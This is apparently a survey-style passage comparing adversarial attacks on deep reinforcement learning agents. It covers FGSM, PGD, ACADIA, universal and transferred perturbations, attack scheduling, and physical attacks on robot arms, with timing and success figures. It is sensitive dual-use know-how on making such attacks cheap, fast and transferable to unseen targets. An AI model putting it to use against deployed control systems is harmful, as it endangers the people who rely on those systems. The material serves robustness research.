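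This casts doubt on whether UAP-S's lead over OSFW(U) would hold in a transfer attack. OSFW(U) averages gradients over several states, much as FLARE does, so it might well transfer better than UAP-S to a target that differs from the surrogate. However, Tekgul and Asokan did not test OSFW(U), and the extra term that FLARE uses to prevent transfer to independent policies may also affect the result.

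That extra term makes FLARE's main results a poor test of transfer, but one experiment omits it. To test whether a dishonest accuser could claim someone else's policy, Tekgul and Asokan computed ordinary universal perturbations on the accuser's policy and applied them to others with the same architecture and training algorithm. In Pong, the policy that played most like the accuser's chose the same action in 37% of perturbed states for DQN, 45% for A2C and 56% for PPO. The other policies averaged 1%, 32% and 56%. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 barely changed the DQN and A2C figures but raised agreement with the most similar PPO policy to 78%.

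These percentages do not show how much return an agent would lose. If a perturbation pushes the accuser's policy into one wrong action and the target into another, the two disagree even though the attack has worked on both. Kos and Song noticed that Pong's six actions have only three different effects, so some disagreements in that game are harmless. Tekgul and Asokan also limited each perturbation to 40 states to protect the agent's score. The experiment does suggest that universal perturbations affect separately trained DQN policies less consistently than PPO policies.

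Korkmaz found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* that the directions in which policies are most sensitive are correlated even across different games, which gives some reason to expect transfer. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* did measure the damage from universal perturbations on separate policies in robot experiments, but those policies had learned by imitation.

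### Perturbing or recomputing less often

An attacker can also save effort by computing fewer perturbations during the game. Kos and Song tested this with FGSM on an A3C agent playing Pong from 42 × 42 grey images, again using the target's own network. They set ε to 0.001 and tried three schedules:

| Schedule | Gradients per episode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb every tenth frame and leave the rest alone | about 125 | weak |
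| Compute a perturbation every tenth frame and reuse it until the next | about 125 | as strong as attacking every frame anew |
| Perturb only when the agent's estimate of the state's value exceeds 1.4 | about 120 | strong |

(The count for the middle schedule assumes an episode of about 1,250 frames, as in the first.)

Reusing each perturbation cuts the number of gradients by 90% with no apparent reduction in damage. A perturbation computed for one frame evidently still works nine frames later, so the attacker gets much of the benefit of a universal perturbation without any offline work. If the same held for Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agent, UAP-S would save computation only after about 286,000 states, or more than five hours of play. The two agents differ in algorithm, image size and number of frames per state, so this figure is only an indication. Reuse still leaves a delay on the frames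 for which the attacker computes a new gradient.

The value-based schedule saves less computation than reuse, because the attacker has to run the network on every frame to decide whether to attack. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, an episode takes about 40% of the computation of attacking every frame, compared with 10% for reuse. The schedule's main advantage is that the attacker tampers with fewer than one frame in ten. A high value means the agent is close to scoring, so a wrong action then is especially harmful.

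Kos and Song read these values from the target itself. A transfer attacker would have to estimate them with a surrogate, which would probably make the timing less accurate, since the value predictor that Inkawhich and colleagues trained was noisy. The attacker would also need to adjust the threshold of 1.4 for a different agent.

### Starting from the previous frame's solution

Attacks that do not use gradients can benefit more from earlier frames. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), the attacker sees only the target's action probabilities and changes only a few pixels. In Breakout, changing 0.01% of the input (about three values for an agent that receives 28,224) markedly lowered the scores of all four policies tested, and perturbing 1% of the frames was enough to fool the DQN policy completely.

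The difficulty is finding the right pixels in time. A genetic algorithm can search for them by testing a set of candidate perturbations on the target, then combining and altering the most successful ones to make the next set. With 20 candidates and 25 rounds, for example, the attacker would make 500 queries. At 1 ms each, these would take half a second, or 30 frames of a 60 Hz game, so an attacker who restarts the search for every frame cannot keep up.

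*Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes how to speed up the genetic algorithm by reusing information from neighbouring frames. It compares "anterior case transfer" with two methods based on ways of compressing data into fewer numbers, random projections and principal components. The methods trade off computation time against attack strength. In tests on four policies in six Atari games, they often cut computation time to nearly zero.

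Here "transfer" means reusing a solution from one frame on another, with the same target throughout, so the result is not evidence about transfer from surrogate models. It does suggest that an attacker who can only query the target could keep up with a running game, which the finite-difference attacks on TORCS could not do. A low average time is not enough to ensure this, because the attack will miss the time limit on any frame where the carried-over solution fails and the search has to start again.

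*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to link perturbations over time. It argues that recent attacks guided by future rewards fail to capture how one time step depends on another, so successive perturbations are only weakly correlated. If this is right, carrying information from frame to frame could make an attack more damaging as well as faster.

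## What extra gradient steps cost and what they gain

FGSM uses only a small part of the time between two frames. An attacker could use the rest to take more gradient steps on each input, which might produce a more damaging perturbation. The most detailed measurements of how much these steps help come from attacks computed on the target's own weights, and the improvement may not carry over to transfer attacks.

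### How many steps fit in a frame

If every step of a many-step attack costs as much as FGSM, the number that fits is the time available divided by FGSM's time. Tekgul and Marchal's timings give:

| Target | Time available | One step | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 12 |
| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 7 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 25 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 22 |

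An attacker has time only for short multi-step attacks on the Pong agents, because 20 steps would take 26 ms against the DQN agent and 42 ms against the PPO agent. Using a network trained in advance to output perturbations avoids this problem.

The calculation assumes that computation time grows in proportion to the number of steps. More steps would fit in the available time if some of FGSM's 1.3 ms is overhead that occurs only once per attack, as moving the input to the processor may be. Fewer would fit if each step also had to update a running average, as attacks with momentum do.

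Timings for ACADIA, a set of 20-step attacks, provide a rough check on whether attack time grows in proportion to the number of steps. FGSM, a one-step attack, took 6 ms on the same machine, so 20 steps would take 120 ms at that rate. The three ACADIA variants took 82 to 138 ms. If the ratios of measured to predicted time were the same for Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agent, 10 to 18 steps would fit in a frame.

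### Twenty steps on the target's own weights

Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, in *ACADIA* (2022), combine several refinements of FGSM that other researchers had devised for image classifiers. Each variant first shifts every input value up or down at random by the step size α, because the gradient at the original input can be a poor guide to the surrounding region. It then takes 20 steps, keeping the total change within ε:

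- iACADIA moves every value by α along the sign of the gradient, so it is almost the same as PGD.
- miACADIA moves along the sign of a running direction that includes momentum.
- aiACADIA gives each value its own step size, using Adam, an optimiser that usually trains networks.

Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

mₖ = μ₁mₖ₋₁ + (1 − μ₁)gₖ

vₖ = μ₂vₖ₋₁ + (1 − μ₂)gₖ²

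It then moves each value by α · mₖ / √(vₖ + β), where β is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v alone is called RMSProp scaling. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign and size, the ratio approaches 1 and the pixel moves by about α. If the gradient alternates between +g and −g, the average m nearly cancels, and with μ₁ = 0.9 the pixel soon moves by only about 5% of α per step. An attack that uses only the sign would move that pixel back and forth by the full α.

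The targets were DQN agents in Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner, and PPO agents controlling a simulated walking robot. In every test, the attacker used the target's own weights to compute the perturbations. The attacks perturbed every observation, with ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) and α = 2/255. The DQN experiments ran on a two-core cloud processor.

The table gives the Pong results. An untargeted attack succeeds if the agent takes any action other than its original choice. A targeted attack succeeds only if the agent takes an action the attacker picked, here at random. The defended agent was trained with RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues. The times and the last two columns are for untargeted attacks.

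| Attack (steps) | Time per input | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Success on defended agent | Return of defended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (1) | 6 ms | 85% | 35% | 28% | +20.7 |
| PGD (20) | 94 ms | 100% | 100% | 99% | −20.9 |
| Momentum (20) | 128 ms | 100% | 99% | 75% | −20.5 |
| iACADIA (20) | 82 ms | 100% | 100% | 99% | −20.9 |
| miACADIA (20) | 126 ms | 100% | 100% | 99% | −20.9 |
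| aiACADIA (20) | 138 ms | 100% | 100% | 99% | −21.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner (20) | 21 ms | 100% | 16% | 3% | +20.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner (1,000) | 716 ms | 100% | 100% | 3% | +20.9 |

Against undefended agents, the extra steps changed more actions but barely reduced the return further. In Pong, FGSM changed 85% of the actions, which was enough to bring the return down to −21, the lowest possible. In BankHeist, FGSM and the two ACADIA variants with momentum all left 0 points. In RoadRunner, FGSM left 100 points and aiACADIA left 23, a small difference in a game where one weak attack left 11,700. FGSM left the walking robot with 52 points, the same as miACADIA and aiACADIA and fewer than PGD (71). At this bound, one gradient step did about as much damage as several, so a smaller ε would have been a better test of what more steps can add.

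More steps helped much more when the attacker wanted a particular action. FGSM forced the chosen action 35% of the time in Pong and 43% in RoadRunner, while miACADIA forced it 100% and 98% of the time. A targeted attack has to make the chosen action look better than every alternative, while an untargeted one only has to make some other action look better than the agent's original choice. The 16% for the 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack is about the rate expected with no attack, because Pong has six actions and a randomly picked target matches the agent's own choice about one time in six.

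Extra steps reversed the result only for the defended Pong agent, which won by nearly the maximum margin under FGSM and lost by nearly the maximum under 20-step PGD. They mattered much less in the other games. FGSM left the defended BankHeist agent with 0 points, even though it changed only 47% of the agent's actions. It left the defended RoadRunner agent with 247 points, compared with 0 under miACADIA and aiACADIA.

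Ali and colleagues also attacked a walking robot defended by ATLA (alternating training of learned adversaries), which trains an agent against an attacker that learns alongside it. The robot's return was about 4,000 without an attack, 351 under FGSM, 321 under the best ACADIA variant and −14 under the 1,000-step Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini–Wagner limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, while the others limit the largest change to any single value, so the perturbation sizes are not matched.

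miACADIA differs from the ordinary momentum attack mainly in its random start, which raised the success rate on the defended Pong agent from 75% to 99%. The return barely changed, because the agent was already losing almost every point. Momentum helped most in targeted attacks in RoadRunner, where it raised the success rate from 76% with iACADIA to 98% with miACADIA. The random start added little there, since the ordinary momentum attack reached 96% without it.

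The paper's headline claim that ACADIA is nine times faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack is based on comparing 20 steps of ACADIA with 1,000 of Carlini–Wagner. With 20 steps, Carlini–Wagner took 21 ms and also reduced the undefended Pong agent's score to −21, though the BankHeist agent still scored 550. It took about 1 ms per step, against 4 to 7 ms for the other many-step attacks, even though all of them compute gradients. Implementation may therefore have affected each attack's speed as much as the number of steps did.

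Ali and colleagues call any time under 140 ms realistic for real applications. But an Atari agent making 15 decisions a second has only 67 ms between decisions, so even the fastest ACADIA variant would be too slow on their processor. An attacker might get around this by applying each perturbation a few frames late and reusing it. Kos and Song found that an FGSM perturbation still worked nine frames later, but they did not test many-step attacks.

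### Whether extra steps help on another network

Many-step momentum attacks were no stronger than one-step attacks when Inkawhich and colleagues computed them on separate surrogates. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) found a similar limit for PGD on image classifiers in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*. They computed perturbations on one network and tested them on ten others. Averaged over the ten, PGD succeeded on 13.4% of images with 10 steps, 14.1% with 20 and 13.7% with 40, so quadrupling the computation gained only 0.3 percentage points.

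Their own method, BMAT, spends the extra computation on transfer itself. It has three parts:

1. While the attacker improves the perturbation, the surrogate's weights also change slightly to resist it, so that a perturbation cannot succeed by exploiting one quirk of a fixed network.
2. The attacker tests the result on a second network, which is not the target, and uses the outcome to choose a better starting perturbation.
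3. After a few rounds, an ordinary 10-step attack begins from that starting point.

This raised the average success rate to 18.6%. On networks that label every pixel of a street scene, BMAT did less damage than PGD to the surrogate but more to other networks. Liu and colleagues measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones on a scale from 0 to 100, where the unattacked networks scored 72 to 80. PGD reduced the overlap to 0.8 on the surrogate and 15.0 on a deeper version of the same network, while BMAT reduced it to 1.3 and 4.5.

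Transfer of this kind takes a lot of time and memory. Adding BMAT to a strong baseline that combines momentum with random resizing of the image raised the success rate from 39.5% to 46.5%, but it also tripled memory use and increased the time per image from 0.35 to 1.5 seconds, which is 90 frames at 60 frames a second. Each pass would be faster on an Atari network, which is much smaller than these image networks, but the 40 backward passes in one of the comparisons would still take about 52 ms at 1.3 ms each. None of these experiments tested the method on a reinforcement learning agent.

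### Learning when to attack

An attacker can also do the extra computation before the game starts. In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022), a second DQN observes the game and decides at each step whether to perturb the input. When it does, FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner computes the perturbation using the target's own weights.

The attacking agent trains for up to 10 million steps to maximise a score that rewards both damage and restraint:

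score = ½ (successes/attacks − attacks/steps) + ½ (R_max − R)/(R_max − R_min)

A success is a perturbation that changes the target's action, R is the target's return, and R_max and R_min are its highest and lowest possible values. In one Pong example, the attacker perturbed 4% of the steps and changed the action in 98% of those, and the target finished with a return of −11.4. The first bracket is 0.94 and the second term's fraction is 0.77, which gives a score of 0.86.

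With PGD perturbations, the learned schedule scored higher than both uniformly distributed attacks and attacks timed by Lin and colleagues' rule in all five Atari games tested. Its largest gain over the timing rule was in Ms. Pac-Man (0.82 against 0.65). With FGSM in Pong, however, the timing rule scored 0.86 and the learned schedule 0.85.

Li and colleagues then trained a schedule with one perturbation method and used it with another in Seaquest:

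| Method during training | Used with FGSM | Used with PGD | Used with Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| PGD | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Only the schedule, which sets when to attack, is transferred here. The perturbations are computed afresh each time and the target agent stays the same, so the table is not evidence that perturbations transfer between policies.

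An attacker might save time during the game by training the schedule with PGD and then attacking with FGSM, which scored at least as well as PGD with every schedule. The differences are small, though, and each score is an average of only three tests.

Li and colleagues conclude that schedules learned with the more complex Carlini–Wagner method transfer better than those learned with FGSM. Their evidence is that the Carlini–Wagner schedule improved when they switched to another method. But it started from a low score of 0.69, and with FGSM or PGD it did worse than both of the other schedules. It probably improved because the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were weak in this setting.

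Schedules transferred less well between games. One trained in Seaquest scored 0.04 in Pong, compared with 0.98 for one trained in Pong. Several other combinations scored around 0.5. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of some ability to transfer, but an attacker would also score almost 0.5 by perturbing a single step of a long Pong game and changing one action, even if the agent lost no points.

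### A network that outputs the perturbation

He and colleagues go further and train a network to produce the perturbation itself. Their Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) learns from recorded episodes in which simpler attacks, such as FGSM, perturbed an agent. One network estimates the long-term value to the attacker, Q(s, a, δ), of adding perturbation δ in state s when the agent's action is a. Another estimates a reference value V(s, a). The difference A = Q − V is the perturbation's advantage, which AAT compresses to

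Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

so that its size never exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 1, for example, advantages of 0.1 and 10 become 0.09 and 0.91. This prevents one badly overestimated perturbation from dominating the training.

A transformer then learns to output perturbations with high advantages. It takes in the states, actions and perturbations from the last 5, 10 and 20 steps, so each new perturbation can build on earlier ones. In a simulated football game, the gradient attacks mostly made the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass to an opponent.

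Running AAT took 1.5 to 2.6 ms per input in six environments, well within the time limits above. FGSM took 4.3 to 9.6 ms, but He and colleagues describe their version as computing gradients over multiple steps. A one-step attack might be as fast as AAT. Tekgul and Marchal measured 1.3 ms for one in Pong, though on different equipment.

The experiments include white-box attacks and attacks computed on a substitute policy. The table gives average returns over ten runs in Breakout. EDGE picks out critical moments and perturbs them with Carlini–Wagner, and advRL-GAN is Yu and Sun's attack.

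| Attack | DQN, own weights | DQN, surrogate | PPO, own weights | PPO, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 355.8 | 426.6 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 118.3 | 40.6 | 130.3 |
| EDGE | 43.3 | 56.9 | 50.3 | 60.8 |
| advRL-GAN | 32.4 | 40.6 | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 28.3 | 6.9 | 20.2 |

Using a substitute policy, AAT removed 92% of the DQN agent's return and 95% of the PPO agent's, while FGSM removed 67% and 69%. AAT beat advRL-GAN by 12 percentage points on DQN and 28 on PPO. He et al. also report that the choice of substitute policy made little difference to AAT.

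EDGE did less damage than FGSM when computed on the target's own weights, but much more when computed on a surrogate. This is some evidence that a many-step attack can transfer better than FGSM, contrary to what Inkawhich and colleagues found with momentum. But EDGE also selects when to attack, so the difference may not come from its extra steps.

Adversarial training defends an agent by exposing it to perturbed inputs while it learns. On Pong, FGSM lowered the return of a DQN agent trained this way only from 17.9 to 16.1, while AAT lowered it to −10.2. The results for defended agents do not separate white-box attacks from transferred ones, so they cannot show whether AAT would lower the return as much if it were computed on a surrogate.

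AAT is fast during the game only because it has already been trained on many recorded episodes. In tests on simulated robots, the attack kept improving up to about 30,000 episodes. The recordings also have to contain successful attacks. A DQN agent in Seaquest scored 2,385 without an attack and 360 against an AAT trained on 20,000 episodes in which FGSM had removed more than 80% of the return. Against an AAT trained on recordings of random perturbations, the agent scored 2,326. If each of those 20,000 FGSM episodes lasted 1,000 decisions, recording them would take 20 million perturbations, or about a day of computing at the 4.3 ms per perturbation measured in Seaquest.

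## Perturbations that carry over between environments or need no surrogate

Training a surrogate can take days, and the attacker usually needs the target's own game or simulator to do it. Some attacks avoid one or both of these requirements by changing the image without using a neural network, or by reusing perturbations computed in a different game or on a different version of a robot.

### Image changes that ignore the policy

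Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied six simple image changes to double DQN agents in five Atari games. (Double DQN is a version of DQN that corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values.) The changes were:

- brightness and contrast: multiply every pixel value by α and add β;
- blur: replace each pixel with the median of a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 square around it;
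- rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees;
- a shift of at most two pixels in each direction;
- a perspective change that moves the corners of the image by at most one to three pixels;
- compression artefacts, which remove fine detail.

None of these perturbations uses the target's weights, its outputs or a surrogate. For comparison, Korkmaz also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the target's own network. The table gives the impact of each, averaged over ten runs. Impact is the return lost as a fraction of the most the agent could lose. A smaller perceptual distance means the changed screen looks more like the original.

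| Change | Bank Heist: impact | distance | James Bond: impact | distance | River Raid: impact | distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (white-box) | 0.98 | 0.066 | 0.45 | 0.262 | 0.93 | 0.271 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.031 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 0.95 | 0.215 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.167 | 0.64 | 0.071 | 0.95 | 0.144 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.052 | 0.64 | 0.028 | 0.94 | 0.042 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.87 | 0.065 | 0.94 | 0.095 |
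| Perspective | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.87 | 0.012 | 0.97 | 0.042 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.024 | 0.88 | 0.133 | 0.80 | 0.225 |

Across all five games, the simple changes did at least as much damage as Carlini–Wagner in 24 of 30 cases, and had a smaller perceptual distance in 27. Most of the differences in damage are tiny. In Pong, every change left the agent at −19.4 or worse, so the score could hardly fall further. The exception is James Bond, where Carlini–Wagner left the agent with 285 points and moving the picture by one pixel left it with 70. But Carlini–Wagner is a weak benchmark in that game, where it removed only 4% of the possible return in Korkmaz's earlier study, described below.

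These attacks need no gradient, only a quick operation on each frame. However, the settings differ between games, with a rotation of 1.4 degrees in Bank Heist and 5 degrees in Time Pilot. An attacker who cannot test settings on the target would have to tune them on another agent, which would then be a surrogate, or choose a strong setting and risk someone noticing.

### How small is a one-pixel shift?

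Korkmaz measures perceptual distance with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It runs both images through a trained image network and compares the activations inside:

d(s, ŝ) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (yₗ(s) − yₗ(ŝ)) ‖₂²

Here yₗ holds the normalised activations of layer l at each position (h, v) of an Hₗ × Wₗ grid, and wₗ is a fixed set of weights. Two images are close if they produce similar activations, even if many pixels differ.

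Under the max norm, the same changes are very large. If a white ball on a black screen moves by one pixel, the pixels along its edge change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the shift needs ε = 1. In River Raid, the brightness setting turns a pixel value p into 2.4p − 275. If values run from 0 to 255 and are clipped at both ends, a pixel at 114 becomes black, a change of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack limited to ε = 0.01 could not make either change.

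Carlini–Wagner, by contrast, looks for the smallest change by L2 norm and does not limit LPIPS distance, on which it scores 0.61 in Pong, against 0.014 for the perspective change. The result therefore shows only that the norm-bounded attack is not the least visible one by LPIPS. Showing that simple changes beat every gradient attack at equal visibility would require a gradient attack that limits LPIPS distance directly. The right measure also depends on who or what is checking. A person watching the screen might miss a one-pixel shift that a program comparing pixel values would detect.

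### The same changes on adversarially trained agents

Korkmaz then tested the changes in Bank Heist and Pong on two kinds of agent trained to resist perturbations, RADIAL and SA-DDQN (state-adversarial double DQN). SA-DDQN adds a penalty during training if a perturbation within ε could raise another action's Q-value above that of the preferred action.

Rotations, shifts and perspective changes had an impact of about 0.99 or more on both defended and ordinary agents. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust policies than adversarial training, but these figures do not support that, because nearly every agent was at its minimum score. The clearest gap favours a defended agent. In Bank Heist, blur had an impact of 0.003 on SA-DDQN and 0.98 on the ordinary agent.

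The better evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made the adversarially trained agent collapse but barely affected the ordinary one. If pixel values run to 255, that is a uniform change of only 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Korkmaz argues that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine patterns to the image, so training against them leaves the agent exposed to broad changes such as brightness. The measured frequency content of the images is consistent with this, but a proper test would require training agents against broad changes and checking whether they become vulnerable to fine patterns instead.

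### One perturbation for other episodes and other games

In an earlier study, Korkmaz tested whether a perturbation computed on one screen still works on others. Korkmaz picked a random screen from one episode, computed a perturbation that changes the agent's action there, scaled it to a fixed L2 norm, and added it to every screen of another episode, from either the same game or a different one. The norm was low enough that Gaussian noise of the same size did little harm.

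The study used Carlini–Wagner and an elastic-net attack, which also penalises the L1 norm and so concentrates the change on fewer pixels. An impact of 1 in the table corresponds to the score from taking the worst action in every state. The perturbations in the last two columns come from a policy trained on a different game, and the others, apart from noise, come from the target's own weights.

| Target's game | Gaussian noise | Elastic net, new for each screen | Elastic net, one screen of the same game | Elastic net, one screen of another game | Carlini–Wagner, one screen of another game |
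|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Perturbations computed on another game with the elastic net method removed between 31% and 99% of the possible return. Those computed with Carlini–Wagner did no more damage than noise in three of the six games. Whether a perturbation carries over between games therefore depends heavily on how the attacker computes it. The L1 perturbations of 2017 showed a similar advantage, as they lost little of their effect when the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm.

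Using one fixed perturbation often did more harm than using a new one for each screen. In James Bond, the new perturbations pushed the agent towards various wrong actions, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, and the agent got stuck.

Korkmaz shows how this can happen with a linear policy, which gives each action a a weight vector w_a and picks the action with the highest score w_a · s. Adding c·w_b to the input raises the score of action b by c‖w_b‖² in every state. If the other weight vectors are not too similar to w_b, the other actions' scores rise by less, and a large enough c makes the policy pick b in every state. With 28,224 inputs, a random perturbation of the same length is nearly at right angles to w_b and typically changes b's score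 by only about 1/√28,224, or 0.6%, as much. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the experiments as evidence that deep policies learn an approximately linear structure. But linearity only explains why one perturbation works on many screens. The perturbation would work on a policy for another game only if w_b also pointed in a similar direction in both networks.

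The perturbations also worked on SA-DDQN agents when the surrogate was an ordinary double DQN policy. Perturbations from the same game had an impact of 0.40 in Road Runner, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 1.00 in Pong. Those from a different game had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66, while noise had an impact of 0.06 or less. Korkmaz says the two kinds of policy share "the exact same" sensitive directions, but this is too strong, since the same-game attack took away only 40% of what the Road Runner agent could lose.

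An attacker could exploit this by training or downloading a surrogate for any convenient Atari game and computing a single perturbation. Even 1,000 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack took Ali and colleagues well under a second. The attacker would still not know which source game to use, and that choice affects how well the attack works.

### Training an attacker on many versions of a robot

Pan and colleagues assume the attacker cannot query the target and does not have its exact training environment. The attacker still needs an adjustable simulator of the same robot and must know what each number in the robot's observation means.

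The method borrows domain randomisation, which trains a network in many varied simulations so that it copes with one it has not seen. Here the network is the attacker. It reads the observation s and outputs

s̃ = s + ε · tanh(f(s))

where tanh keeps each change within ε. The network f learns by reinforcement learning with the sign of the surrogate's reward reversed. A further term in the loss lowers the surrogate's own estimate of how good the perturbed state is.

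The surrogates for HalfCheetah and Walker2d covered 21 sets of body masses, five sizes of action space, five reward functions, four training algorithms and networks of two to four layers. In most tests the surrogates varied in one of these respects, and the target had a setting that the attacker had not trained on. Training the surrogates and attack networks took "a few days". During an attack, each observation needs only one pass through a small network.

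Attackers trained on varied surrogates did more damage than those trained without variation when the body masses, network or action space was unfamiliar. Pan and colleagues report the returns only in charts. Many of the charts divide the return by the return under a white-box PGD attack, so they compare the two attacks but don't show what share of its original return the agent lost.

The attack sometimes outperformed the white-box attacks, but those were weak baselines. They lowered the estimated value of each state, and Tekgul and Marchal found with their own robots that this doesn't necessarily change what the policy does. The unfamiliar action spaces were also an easy test, because the simulator discarded extra actions and set missing ones to zero.

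Unfamiliar reward functions were harder because a perturbation that hurts a policy trained on one reward function can help a policy trained on another. The five reward functions in Walker2d reward different speeds, one of which is zero. A perturbation that stops a running robot would ruin most of these policies but could help the one rewarded for standing still.

Varying everything at once did not reliably improve the attack. A surrogate trained with the target's algorithm was not always best either. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.2, an attacker trained against a SAC (soft actor-critic) policy harmed a DDPG target more than an attacker trained against a DDPG policy did. Pan and colleagues suggest that the SAC policy explored more and so exposed more of the robot's weak points.

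### Harmful states tried on other policies

The attacks above distort the agent's observations. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, the attacker nudges the robot, as a bump in the ground might, and the policy still receives the robot's correct position. The attack succeeds if the policy then breaks a safety rule, for example by letting the robot's body drop too low.

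The attacker finds harmful nudges by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the simulations run so far and uses it to choose the next nudge. For each state along a safe run, the search simulates 10 random nudges and then 30 chosen using the model. A run of 1,000 steps therefore takes 40,000 simulations, each up to 1,000 steps long. The attacker needs no weights or gradients, but has to run the policy throughout the search.

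The experimenters then started other policies for the same robot in the harmful states. States found on the DDPG policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, led to a violation more than 78% of the time on every other Ant policy. Random nudges of the same size did so in under 6% of simulations. States transferred less often between HalfCheetah policies, and those found on the SAC policy seldom led to violations on the others. As with the Hopper policies described earlier, the rates depended on the direction of transfer.

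### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, attacked policies trained by reinforcement learning (PPO). A gripper with a camera on its wrist had to reach a soup can, and the attacker placed a specially coloured mustard bottle nearby. The attack optimises the bottle's colours in simulation, without bounds and over many distances and angles, so that the policy steers towards the bottle. The optimisation took about five hours on one graphics card, and the attacker computes nothing once the bottle is in place.

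On the surrogate, which used an image network called ResNet18, the gripper missed the can in 81% of episodes and went to the bottle in 79%. On three policies with other image networks, the rates were:

- ResNet34: 78% missed the can, 71% went to the bottle;
- VGG16: 70% and 60%;
- Inception-v3: 70% and 57%.

When Lee and colleagues optimised the bottle's colours only to disturb the surrogate's actions, without drawing the gripper anywhere, the gripper missed the can in 15% of episodes, so a patterned bottle is not enough by itself. They also put printed cubes and cylinders in front of a real robot in four arrangements, with 30 trials for each. The robot failed in 60% to 77% of trials. Those trials tested transfer from simulation to reality, not from one policy to another.

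*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* studies policies trained by imitation. Transfer was clearer on the harder tasks. Lift is the easiest, Can is harder, and Square requires the most precision. The table gives success rates under random perturbations and under universal perturbations (ε = 0.0625) from Diffusion Policy, which was generally the most damaging surrogate for targets trained with other algorithms.

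| Target | Lift: random | from surrogate | Can: random | from surrogate | Square: random | from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 100% | 93% | 72% | 1% | 64% | 4% |
| LSTM-GMM | 41% | 16% | 83% | 11% | 41% | 0% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% | 100% | 93% | 50% | 68% | 22% |

### Similar features or a fragile task

Transfer has two competing explanations. Separately trained networks may learn to rely on the same input features, so that one perturbation causes errors in all of them. In that case, an attacker benefits from building a surrogate that resembles the target. Alternatively, the task may leave so little room for error that almost any disturbance ruins any policy, and a crude surrogate, or none, is enough.

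Korkmaz favours an explanation based on features, and argues that these features belong to the training environments rather than to particular policies. The transfer between games is good evidence that one game's difficulty doesn't explain the results. It is weaker evidence that the environments are responsible, because the policies also shared a training method and Atari software. Korkmaz tested four versions of double DQN in Pong, and a perturbation from one had an impact of 1.0 on all four. But the versions differed only in whether the network estimates state values separately and in how past experience is sampled during training, and Pong agents failed under almost every attack in the study.

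Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that features matter. All four policies faced the same task, but the bottle attracted the ResNet34 policy, whose network was the most closely related to the surrogate's, 12 to 15 percentage points more often than the others. However, they tested only one policy per network, so the ResNet34 policy may just have been easier to fool in general.

The imitation results fit the task explanation better. A gripper can be slightly off and still lift a cube, but the same error may stop it from fitting a nut onto a rod. The perturbation could therefore do more damage on Square than on Lift even if it changed the actions by the same amount. Still, all five algorithms used the same type of image network, so shared features could also contribute, and the paper does not determine the cause.

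Most of the states in which the Bayesian search found violations on the Ant DDPG policy were survivable. A second policy, trained for safety, prevented 94% of those violations when it took over in states that the detector flagged as dangerous. The extreme version of the task explanation, that no policy could recover because, for instance, the robot is already falling, therefore cannot apply to many states, though the experimenters acknowledge that it may apply to some. The other Ant policies usually failed in the same states too, perhaps because they had also rarely started from such positions in training. The one-pixel shift in Atari could work for the same reason, if the agents never saw a misaligned screen while learning.

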